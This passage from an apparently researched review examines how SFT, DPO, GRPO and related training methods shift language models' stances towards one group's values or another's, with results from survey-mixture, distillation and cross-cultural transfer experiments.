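Xiao and colleagues correct this by dropping the reference model from the penalty. The model then maximises r(y) − log π(y), which rewards it for spreading its probability over many responses, and the best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)). If one of two answers has a reward 0.405 higher than the other, this policy gives them 60% and 40% of the time, whatever model training started from. They call this preference matching and want it only for questions without a single correct answer. If 40% of raters chose the wrong paracetamol dose, for example, the model shouldn't give that dose 40% of the time.

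Without modification, the method made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because the new term rewards variety of any kind and nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. A conditional version applies the new term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest. It reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and its responses became more than twice as long.

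Those divergences measure agreement with the reward model, which may differ from agreement with people. For the three answers about the shop, exact matching gives 51% for the arrangement, 38% for own plans and 11% for taking over, while the raters' first choices were 40%, 60% and 0%. Matching removes the penalty's bias but keeps the Borda count.

A model that reproduces the raters' 60/40 split exactly can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose users divide 60/40 between groups A and B, as the raters do, and everyone in A wants one answer while everyone in B wants the other. A model that always gives A's answer satisfies 60% of users. A model that randomly gives A's answer 60% of the time and B's answer 40% of the time satisfies 52%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. B's users get their answer 40% of the time instead of never, but A's users lose more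 in total than B's gain. Matching the split is fairer to the minority, though the model still doesn't choose answers according to what each user wants.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores can erase the difference between a large lead and a small one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out the consequences in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. With two sampled answers whose scores differ, the better one always receives +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap was 0.405 points or 4. In the limit of many samples the gap cancels as well when there are only two possible answers. If those answers start out equally likely, Vojnovic and Yun's condition for a stable policy puts the probability of the higher-scoring one at

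½ × (1 + 1 / √(1 + β²))

With GRPO, the model gives the majority's preferred answer about 85% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.1, compared with 60% and 98% under standard training on the same 60/40 data. A 51/49 split leads to the same 85%, because the result depends only on which answer scores higher and not on the size of its lead. The analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update and assumes that the reward model gives each answer a fixed score.

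A different effect, which Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) examine in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, appears when each group has its own standard for a good answer. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it satisfies the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let p now stand for a group's pass rate, the share of sampled answers that satisfy its members. The rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so after normalisation a pass is worth √((1 − p) / p) and a failure −√(p / (1 − p)). The average size of these values, weighted by how often each occurs, is 2√(p(1 − p)), which Wang and colleagues treat as the strength of the group's training signal.

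| Pass rate p | Value of a pass | Value of a failure | Average size | Average size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that groups with middling pass rates dominate training, even when every group supplies the same amount of data. They attribute this to the normalisation, but the last column shows that normalisation reduces the imbalance. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the easy and hard groups would have 36% of the middle group's signal. Dividing by the standard deviation produces the square-root weighting, which raises that to 60%. The imbalance arises because a prompt on which nearly every answer passes, or nearly every answer fails, offers few contrasts to learn from.

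If a model rarely expresses a group's norms, it can fail to learn them because there is no contrast between the rewards its samples receive. With eight samples and a pass rate of 10%, there is a 43% chance that no sample passes. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 92%. When no sample passes, all eight rewards are zero, so every normalised value is zero and the model learns nothing about that group from the prompt.

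The proposed remedy is personalised GRPO (P-GRPO), which keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards a group has received and normalises each new reward against those. If a group's historical pass rate is 50% and all eight samples for a new prompt pass, GRPO gives each sample zero and P-GRPO gives each +1. But a bonus that every sample receives cancels out of the expected update, so any lasting difference should come mainly from the changed divisor. When the current samples have the same mean and spread as the group's history, the two methods give identical values. The table above describes that case, so P-GRPO would also produce 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60 there, and the reweighting argument alone doesn't explain why the method should help.

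On a film-recommendation dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with P-GRPO picked the film a user watched next with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% after GRPO. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters of users narrowed only from 12.5 points to 11.3. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain, so the clusters have to reflect real differences in preference. P-GRPO also needs every user assigned to a group or cluster during training, and in the film task the prompt described the user's age, gender and occupation. It cannot recover groups from anonymous pooled data.

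### When a model can separate the groups

The average that a reward model learns for a prompt reflects the people who rated responses to similar prompts, so it shifts when the wording is a clue to the user's group. Suppose 80% of B's users mention their parents' wishes when they ask about the shop, and only 10% of A's do. Among prompts that mention them, 84% come from B, and the arrangement scores 1.67 points higher. Among the rest, 87% come from A, and own plans scores 1.91 points higher. A model that gives the higher-scoring answer in each case would give 86% of users their own group's answer, up from 60%. The 10% of A's users who mention their parents' wishes would get B's answer, and the 20% of B's users who don't would get A's.

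This works only if the people who write the prompts also judge the responses, as in PRISM. In much preference data, raters judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. The phrase is then evidence about the writer, not the rater, so the 60/40 average applies to both kinds of prompt unless raters try to judge on the writer's behalf.

Developers can also give the reward model a group label so that it learns p_A and p_B separately. The language model also needs the label when it answers; otherwise it must still use one policy for everyone. Even with a single policy, labels used only in training can change which answer wins. Suppose 70% of the data comes from A, where 75% choose own plans, and 30% from B, where only 2% do. Pooled choices favour own plans by 53 to 47, a reward lead of 0.12. Separate reward models give leads of +1.10 for A and −3.89 for B, and their weighted average is −0.40,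 which favours the arrangement. This average treats B's near-unanimity as a strong preference, as Bradley-Terry scores do by construction, but people can agree about something that none of them cares much about. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies training for the worst-off group, which also requires developers to know or infer the groups.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally large groups that each value only their own answer. They show that every policy that ignores who is asking has an average utility of one half, whatever mix of the two answers it gives, while a policy that can see group membership reaches 1. They note that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and saved memories that could supply this information. But they also prove that observing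 information unrelated to what people want can't improve the worst-case guarantee, even for a method designed to protect every group.

Conversation history can also separate users without anyone assigning them to a group. Gârbacea suggests placing past interactions or stated preferences in the model's context. If the daughter wrote last week that she never makes big decisions without her parents, that is better evidence about her than her nationality. But the reward model can learn from such remarks only if its training pairs include the raters' own histories. Long histories also have to be summarised to fit the context, and the summary can omit a relevant remark.

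When none of this information is available, a reward model can still indicate that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They did not tell the models which criterion applied to each pair. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a model trained only on helpfulness. It also preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness.

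In one version of the distributional model, the text explained 53% of the variation in scores after training on the mixture, compared with 89% after training on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. The drop correctly indicated that something outside the text was influencing the raters. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of their score distributions cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This cautious ranking suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety better than one between two groups' norms. A wide distribution for "follow your own plans" shows that the advice is contested but not which users want it, and avoiding every contested answer would deny both groups the advice they prefer.

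## Which training stage sets a group's values, and which can change them

The calculations in the previous section cover a single round of preference training. Real models go through several, and each round starts from the model the last one produced. Two controlled studies show which rounds determine a model's final values. Bhatia and colleagues trace the stances in models' ordinary written answers, without tying those stances to any group of people. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues measure which of two groups a model's survey answers match more closely.

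### SFT sets the starting position early

Bhatia and colleagues took 550 value-laden questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They saved copies of each model at intervals during training and had every copy answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates to get a probability of each stance for every topic. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

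Drift magnitude is the change in one of those probabilities over a training stage. For a stance s, with v(s) as its average probability,

M(s) = v(s) at the end of the stage − v(s) at the start

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before v(s) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

During SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training (drift time 0.09). During SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model's neutral stance barely rose (+0.01), but its support for immigration increased (+0.15).

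The stances came from the example answers. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a closer check of 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer, so much of what the Llama model learned as neutrality was GPT-3.5 declining to answer.

Nobody assembled either dataset to teach views on immigration. But a developer who chooses SFT data for its range of tasks also chooses the stances of whoever wrote the example answers, possibly another company's model. A model trained on that data can therefore lean towards some group's norms before any rater from group A has compared two responses.

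Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from much larger models. It compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only the SFT stage after pretraining. The SFT-only and production versions behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe responses, excessive refusals, cheating on a programming task and choices in ethical dilemmas. The tests measured safety behaviour, not the values of groups, and the team doesn't extend the finding to other model families. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering unwanted examples out of the SFT data often works poorly. If the same is true of values, deleting the examples that state A's view may not remove that view from the model.

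Training stages after SFT can still increase a model's bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in the public checkpoints of the OLMo 3 7B model. The total bias score was 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Pretraining and SFT accounted for most of the final score, but the two later stages added 15.7 percentage points.

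### Preference data with and without a value gap

Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between the two responses in a preference pair its value gap. The gap is small in the standard datasets, and training on them had done little to change the models' stances. To find out whether the small gap or the training algorithms were responsible, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of their prompts. They labelled the supporting response "chosen" in one set of runs and the opposing response in another.

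They compared DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is the usual form of reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and trains the model only to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. The table shows drift magnitudes for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback rows show the change in support, and the other rows show the change in the stance that the labels favoured.

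| Topic | Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Supporting response chosen | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Opposing response chosen | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Supporting response chosen | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Opposing response chosen | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
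| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Supporting response chosen | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Opposing response chosen | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

When the preference pairs had a wide value gap, DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that supported or opposed abortion, depending only on the labels. The gap explains much less about the results for PPO and SimPO. PPO shifted the model more with UltraFeedback than with the contrasting pairs, and SimPO followed the labels only when they favoured support. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from standard data as minimal. That description fits abortion better than climate action, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

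The differences between algorithms also have a duller possible cause. The team trained DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other two with 5 × 10⁻⁷, so each DPO update was free to move the model much further. These settings follow published recommendations, so the results may well be typical of practice. But they don't show that PPO preserves values by its nature, and in other runs it didn't. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO on opposing labels raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. Perhaps the Alpaca model, which took sides more often, produced enough opposing answers for the reward model to reinforce. (The appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this condition. At least one set must be a mistake, so it isn't clear which model moved.)

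### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Liu and colleagues compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. Their questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each comparison they keep only questions on which the two groups' majority answers fall on opposite sides of the scale: 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. Half of these are "covered", meaning 25 rewordings of each appear in the training data. The other half are "uncovered" and appear only in the test.

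The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo-2) and five sequences of training stages. SFT always came first, because the base models couldn't yet answer in the required format and nearly always picked the first option. The last stage used one of eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, with group 1's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Any earlier stage used a 50/50 mixture.

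The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's most probable answer matches group 1's majority (n₁) or group 2's (n₂):

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far agreement overshoots the training mixture:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5

For instance, SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers gave the Llama model an agreement score of 0.72, an amplification of 0.12. SFT on data with 80% college graduates' answers gave a score of 0.97.

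The next table shows amplification averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50/50. The highest possible average is 25 points, because agreement can't exceed 100%.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
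| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the imbalance grew in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and sequence. Further checks on the party questions gave broadly the same result with other random seeds, with models that already followed instructions, and with five times as many exam questions as opinions in the SFT data.

Training also changed answers to uncovered questions, despite their negative scores. Agreement rose with group 1's share, mostly between 30% and 70%, but by less than the share itself. In a set of paired Llama models, one leaning towards each group, agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points on covered questions and 29 points on uncovered ones. Almost half of the difference therefore carried over to uncovered questions. The groups' majorities disagree on each of these questions, so the carry-over is displacement, and it extends beyond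 the topics a developer would think to check.

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. A model that learned a 60/40 split perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, so its top answer would always be Democratic and its agreement score would be 1. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification on covered questions remained, but it was smaller for all five sequences. It shrank most for SFT, whose models were the least certain of their answers near a 50/50 mixture. The sequences rank differently under the two scores.

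Vojnovic and Yun's formula predicts that GRPO without a KL penalty, which is how Liu and colleagues ran it, will eventually make the model give the majority's answer every time. Their runs stopped after three passes through the data, which may explain why sequences ending in GRPO showed so little amplification. Liu and colleagues also suggest that DPO concentrates the model's probability on so few answers that its samples have little variety for a later GRPO stage to learn from. This would explain why GRPO amplified least when it followed DPO.

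Reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote a passage of 60 to 120 words supporting whichever answer the mixture called for, and SFT and DPO trained the models on both the passage and the answer. Agreement then stayed close to the training share, so data that was 70% Democratic gave roughly 70% agreement. On questions the training data didn't cover, the mixture had a weaker effect than it did when the models answered directly. The experiment doesn't establish why reasoning made these differences.

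A model trained on equal amounts of data from each group may also not match every group equally well. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce real survey answers, and SFT followed by GRPO usually worked best. But every method did worse for centrist and right-leaning groups, either because of the starting model's leanings or because these groups' answers are harder to learn from surveys.

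### What the models learned from multiple choice

Liu and colleagues report their most awkward result in an appendix. Their models answer with an option's number, so the team reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in their usual order. In most cases this also reversed the effect of training, so a larger Democratic share in the data made the models look more Republican.

These models seem to have learned something closer to "on this question, answer 2" than to a position, because a model that had learned a position would still have chosen it after its number changed. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT and much more after some of the other sequences. Standard instruction-tuned models have a milder form of the problem. Their choices under the reversed order differed from those under other layouts on about half of the questions.

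This makes it doubtful that the agreement score measures values. It affects the comparison between training stages less, because every stage had the same kind of target to learn. But the 29-point difference on uncovered questions is harder to interpret. The evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of covered religion questions, so a model that had only learned to favour high numbers would lean evangelical.

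Survey formats cause problems more generally. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models answered differently in open-ended conversation than in surveys, and their answers to political questionnaires depended more on the prompt than on the model. Bhatia and colleagues avoid these problems by judging written answers, but a stance on abortion isn't the view of a particular group.

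The majority answer is also only a rough measure of a group's views. Liu and colleagues point out that on many of their questions, the two groups' answers have similar distributions and only the most common answer differs. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose an option, a model that switched to it would count as having changed sides, although Republicans would be nearly as likely as Democrats to agree with it. The score can therefore change a lot while the number of satisfied users stays almost the same.

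### How much opposing data it takes to reverse a preference

Liu and colleagues used the party questions to test whether further training can rebalance a model that sides with one group. They used SFT to produce eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture. The table shows the training needed to bring the two most one-sided models back to rough balance on covered questions.

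| Further training | Model trained only on Republican answers | Model trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% Democratic answers | 50% Republican answers |
| DPO | 70% Democratic answers | 60% to 70% Republican answers |
| GRPO | Not reached, even at 100% | 80% Republican answers or more |

A second round of SFT reset the model whatever its starting preference. For all eleven models, agreement crossed 0.5 at a mixture between 40% and 60%. This reset is a form of forgetting, because the model stops favouring the group it favoured before.

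DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, as its formula predicts. A 50/50 mixture implies equal rewards for both answers, so training should not move the model away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood when DPO began. With the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, the formula predicts that a mixture with 60% Democratic answers will multiply the odds of the Democratic answer by 58, and one with 70% will multiply them by about 4,800. A model that began at 1,000 to 1 for the Republican answer would still favor it at 60% but would favor the Democratic answer at 70%, which is close to what happened.

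GRPO couldn't move the all-Republican model at all, presumably because that model never sampled a Democratic answer for the reward to reinforce.

Some of SFT's advantage probably comes from its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which was forty times that of DPO and GRPO. Developers commonly use a higher learning rate for SFT, so the comparison resembles practice, but DPO might have needed less opposing data with a higher learning rate.

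The old preference was harder to correct in sequences that combined DPO and GRPO. In these tests, SFT and the middle stage both used the starting mixture, and only the last stage tried to correct it. When the order was SFT, DPO, GRPO, no final mixture restored the balance for 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When it was SFT, GRPO, DPO, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. The SFT, DPO, GRPO order amplified its training data least but was the hardest to correct on average, so a developer who chose it for its low amplification would have more trouble undoing an early mistake.

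In longer sequences of training stages, the party a model sided with sometimes didn't follow the mixture of answers it was trained on. One Llama model was trained on all-Republican answers in SFT and then all-Democratic answers in DPO. A final round of GRPO on all-Republican answers left it siding with Democrats, while GRPO on a mixture with 30% Democratic answers made it side with Republicans.

The two studies' results for DPO differ because their preference pairs differ. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by SFT, whereas in Liu and colleagues' tests DPO readily moves models from one group's side to the other's. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' data sets one group's answer against the other's, so the value gap between the two answers is as wide as the survey allows. Bhatia and colleagues also got large changes from DPO once they widened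 the gap, using labels that all favored the same side. Such labels were also enough to reverse the most one-sided models in the survey experiment.

So whether SFT sets a model's values depends partly on the preference data developers use. SFT would no longer set them if developers collected pairs of responses that express real differences in values, which Community Alignment's sampling method is meant to produce. Preference training, which now mostly leaves a model's stances unchanged, would then let B's raters correct a model that SFT had tilted towards A, but it would also let A's raters displace B's norms.

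### The same answers from different histories

Two models that give the same answers can respond very differently to an intervention. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 Llama models. They took the questions on which a model gave its favoured group's answer and measured the share of those answers that an intervention changed to the other group's, called the flip rate. The table covers models that sided with Democrats after two stages of training, grouped by the side they took after the first stage.

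| Side after the first SFT stage | Prompt demands the Republican answer | Half of the last stage's update removed | 40 Republican training examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models in the bottom row began with Republican training and were later converted to the other side. Prompts almost never changed their answers, but removing half of the update that had converted them returned 59% of their answers to the Republican side, so the effects of the earlier training evidently remained. Prompts most easily changed the answers of models that began neutral. One possible reason is that SFT on one-sided data made models' answers almost certain, while balanced SFT left them uncertain.

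A low flip rate under prompting is a bad sign for group B. The prompts in this test told the model which option to output, and a model that ignores such an instruction probably won't adapt when a user from B explains which norms apply in her family. The agreement score doesn't measure this. Susceptibility also varied by base model, with Qwen following the instruction on 23% of questions on average and Llama on 15%.

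### Preferences that pass to another model

Developers often have one model write training data for another, usually smaller, one. This is called distillation. Liu and colleagues asked whether a group's preferences travel with data that contains no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had each one answer 5,000 questions from a pronoun-resolution test, a general-knowledge exam or a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained three smaller "student" models on the answers and compared students of opposite teachers:

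preference gap = Agr(student of the teacher leaning to group 1) − Agr(student of the teacher leaning to group 2)

| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B student | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| OLMo-2-1B student | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

The students inherited between 2% and 9% of their teachers' gap on covered questions. Each comparison used at most 100 test questions, so this amounts to a handful of answers. But the averages were positive for every student, task, pair of groups and training sequence, which would be surprising if the effect were pure noise.

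The habit of favouring certain option numbers explains only part of the transfer of preferences. On the pronoun test, which also has numbered options, teachers varied widely, answering "1" on 13% to 95% of questions. But preferences also passed through the exam, which uses letters, and through written solutions to mathematics problems.

Research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, also finds weak transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences written by teachers that favoured a particular animal. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of runs ended with a stronger preference for that animal than any control run, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When one was a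 Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% of runs did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. If traits transfer best within a model family, the Llama student should have inherited the most from the Llama teachers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but on covered questions the OLMo student inherited the most. The transfer may therefore have happened in a different way, perhaps through the wording of the mathematics solutions, which can carry more information than a list of numbers.

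Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences that resemble the teacher's trait without matching it. If opinions behave like these traits, a student could pick up views associated with a group's position, on questions where nobody tested the teacher.

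## Experiments that train on one population's judgements

Liu and colleagues' survey models learned each group's majority answer as though every member had given it. Other teams have trained models on the judgements of individual people, who often disagree with their own group. Showing positive transfer or displacement requires testing a model trained on group A against group B's preferences, but few of these experiments do this. Most train a separate model for each group, then compare it with the other models or with the group it learned from.

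### Raters who differ in gender, politics and race

The practice of grouping raters by identity comes from content moderation. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of Americans label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool labelled every comment. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. (With only five raters per pool, chance alone would produce some gaps of that size.)

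These disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. But 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. So an average over all comments would hide most of the disagreement, much as the average in the invented transfer matrix hid B's losses. Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels.

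Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, extended this kind of experiment to models that write responses. They showed 1,095 people in the US and Germany five prompts each about gender, with a response to each prompt from a model without safety training. The team had told the model to write some of the responses as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the responses probably differed in values more than candidate responses usually do. Participants rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

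Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but an 18% drop in odds means a smaller change in ratings. For example, it would reduce a 50% chance of a higher rating to 45%. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black raters' were 44% higher than White raters'. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales.

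For each of these three contrasts, the team took equal numbers of ratings from both groups and used DPO to train one model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini then scored each response for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

| Models compared | Quality rated and tested | Difference in average score |
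|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The second means that GPT-4o-mini labelled about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware when they came from models trained on liberals' ratings. The toxicity gap is about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity from DPO on everyone's ratings. The gaps in emotional awareness are larger relative to the effect of training, since training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083.

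GPT-4o-mini scored every model's responses using the same definition of each quality. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their agreement with its scores averaged 85%. All four experiments in the paper rely on these scores, and none had women judge responses from the models trained on men's ratings, or men judge responses from the models trained on women's. This makes the results hard to interpret. Black raters saw emotional awareness in more responses than White raters did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black raters' feedback. Those models may have become less attentive to feelings, or they may have learned a kind of attentiveness that Black users would recognise and GPT-4o-mini doesn't. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores of the models trained on White and liberal feedback "improvements", which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the right one.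 The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but not whether either group gained or lost from training on the other's ratings.

The gaps between groups in one quality didn't carry over to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings showed about as much emotional awareness as those trained on men's, and the political and racial gaps in emotional awareness came with no significant gap in toxicity. But training on one quality did change the other. In another experiment by Ali and colleagues, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness did, and training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15. Their conclusion that training on a group's preferences causes no unintended shifts in unrelated qualities is therefore too broad.

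For gender, that failure is weak evidence. If the two qualities had moved in the same proportion, a toxicity gap of 0.035 would have come with a gap in emotional awareness of about 0.01, which would be easy to miss. By the same reasoning, the toxicity gap for politics would have been nearly 0.09, so its absence is stronger evidence.

Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they disagree as much as chance would produce. For toxicity ratings, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. It was 0.38 among both women and men, which means that disagreement was 62% of the chance level. A model trained on women's ratings has therefore learned a small average difference between groups whose members vary widely, and many individual women would agree more with the men's model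 on a given response.

How the team handled this disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.242 when the team kept every individual rating, by 0.229 when it averaged the ratings for each response, by 0.158 when it took a majority vote, and by 0.039 when it kept only the unanimous cases. The unanimous set was smaller, which explains part of its weaker effect. Majority voting and averaging both leave one label per response, so majority voting seems to have done worse because it discards information that averaging keeps.

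### Twelve examples from one Arab country

Some of the most direct measurements of transfer between countries concern knowledge of customs. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) used about 3,200 statements about life in 13 Arab countries, each with one culturally correct ending and two wrong ones. They gave a model 12 examples from one country and tested it across the region. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model on them with DITTO, a variant of DPO that treats the examples as better than the model's own attempts. Some tests were multiple choice, and others used completion, which relies on the probability the model gives to the correct ending.

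In multiple choice, DITTO raised the accuracy of two multilingual models, Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 17.6 percentage points and Gemma-2-9B by 22.8. It made little difference to ALLaM and SILMA, two models built for Arabic whose accuracy started at about 70%. Putting examples in ALLaM's prompt lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points. In completion, the average change for each combination of model and method ranged from −1.3 to +3.5 points.

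Averaged over all models, methods and formats, examples from Syria raised accuracy by 5.0 points, from Jordan by 4.9 and from the UAE by 4.7, while examples from Egypt raised it by 2.5 and from Yemen by 1.6. The UAE was a better source than Egypt on these averages, although Almheiri and colleagues had hoped that a country with plenty of text online, such as Egypt, could help one with less, such as the UAE. Examples from the UAE also tended to help nearby countries more than distant ones, whereas Morocco's tended to help distant countries more.

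The ranking depends on which 12 examples the team chose. When they repeated the test on Gemma and SILMA using only examples about food, Egypt's average gain on those two models rose from 3.3 to 6.2 points and Jordan's fell from 7.4 to 5.6. The original ranking is therefore not enough to conclude that Jordanian culture is easier to generalise from than Egyptian.

As a control, the team tried examples from the US and from two Indonesian provinces, Papua and Aceh. The table gives accuracy on the Arab multiple-choice questions.

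| Source of examples | Qwen2.5-7B, in prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, DITTO | ALLaM-7B, in prompt | ALLaM-7B, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Arab countries, average | 69.3% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 73.3% |

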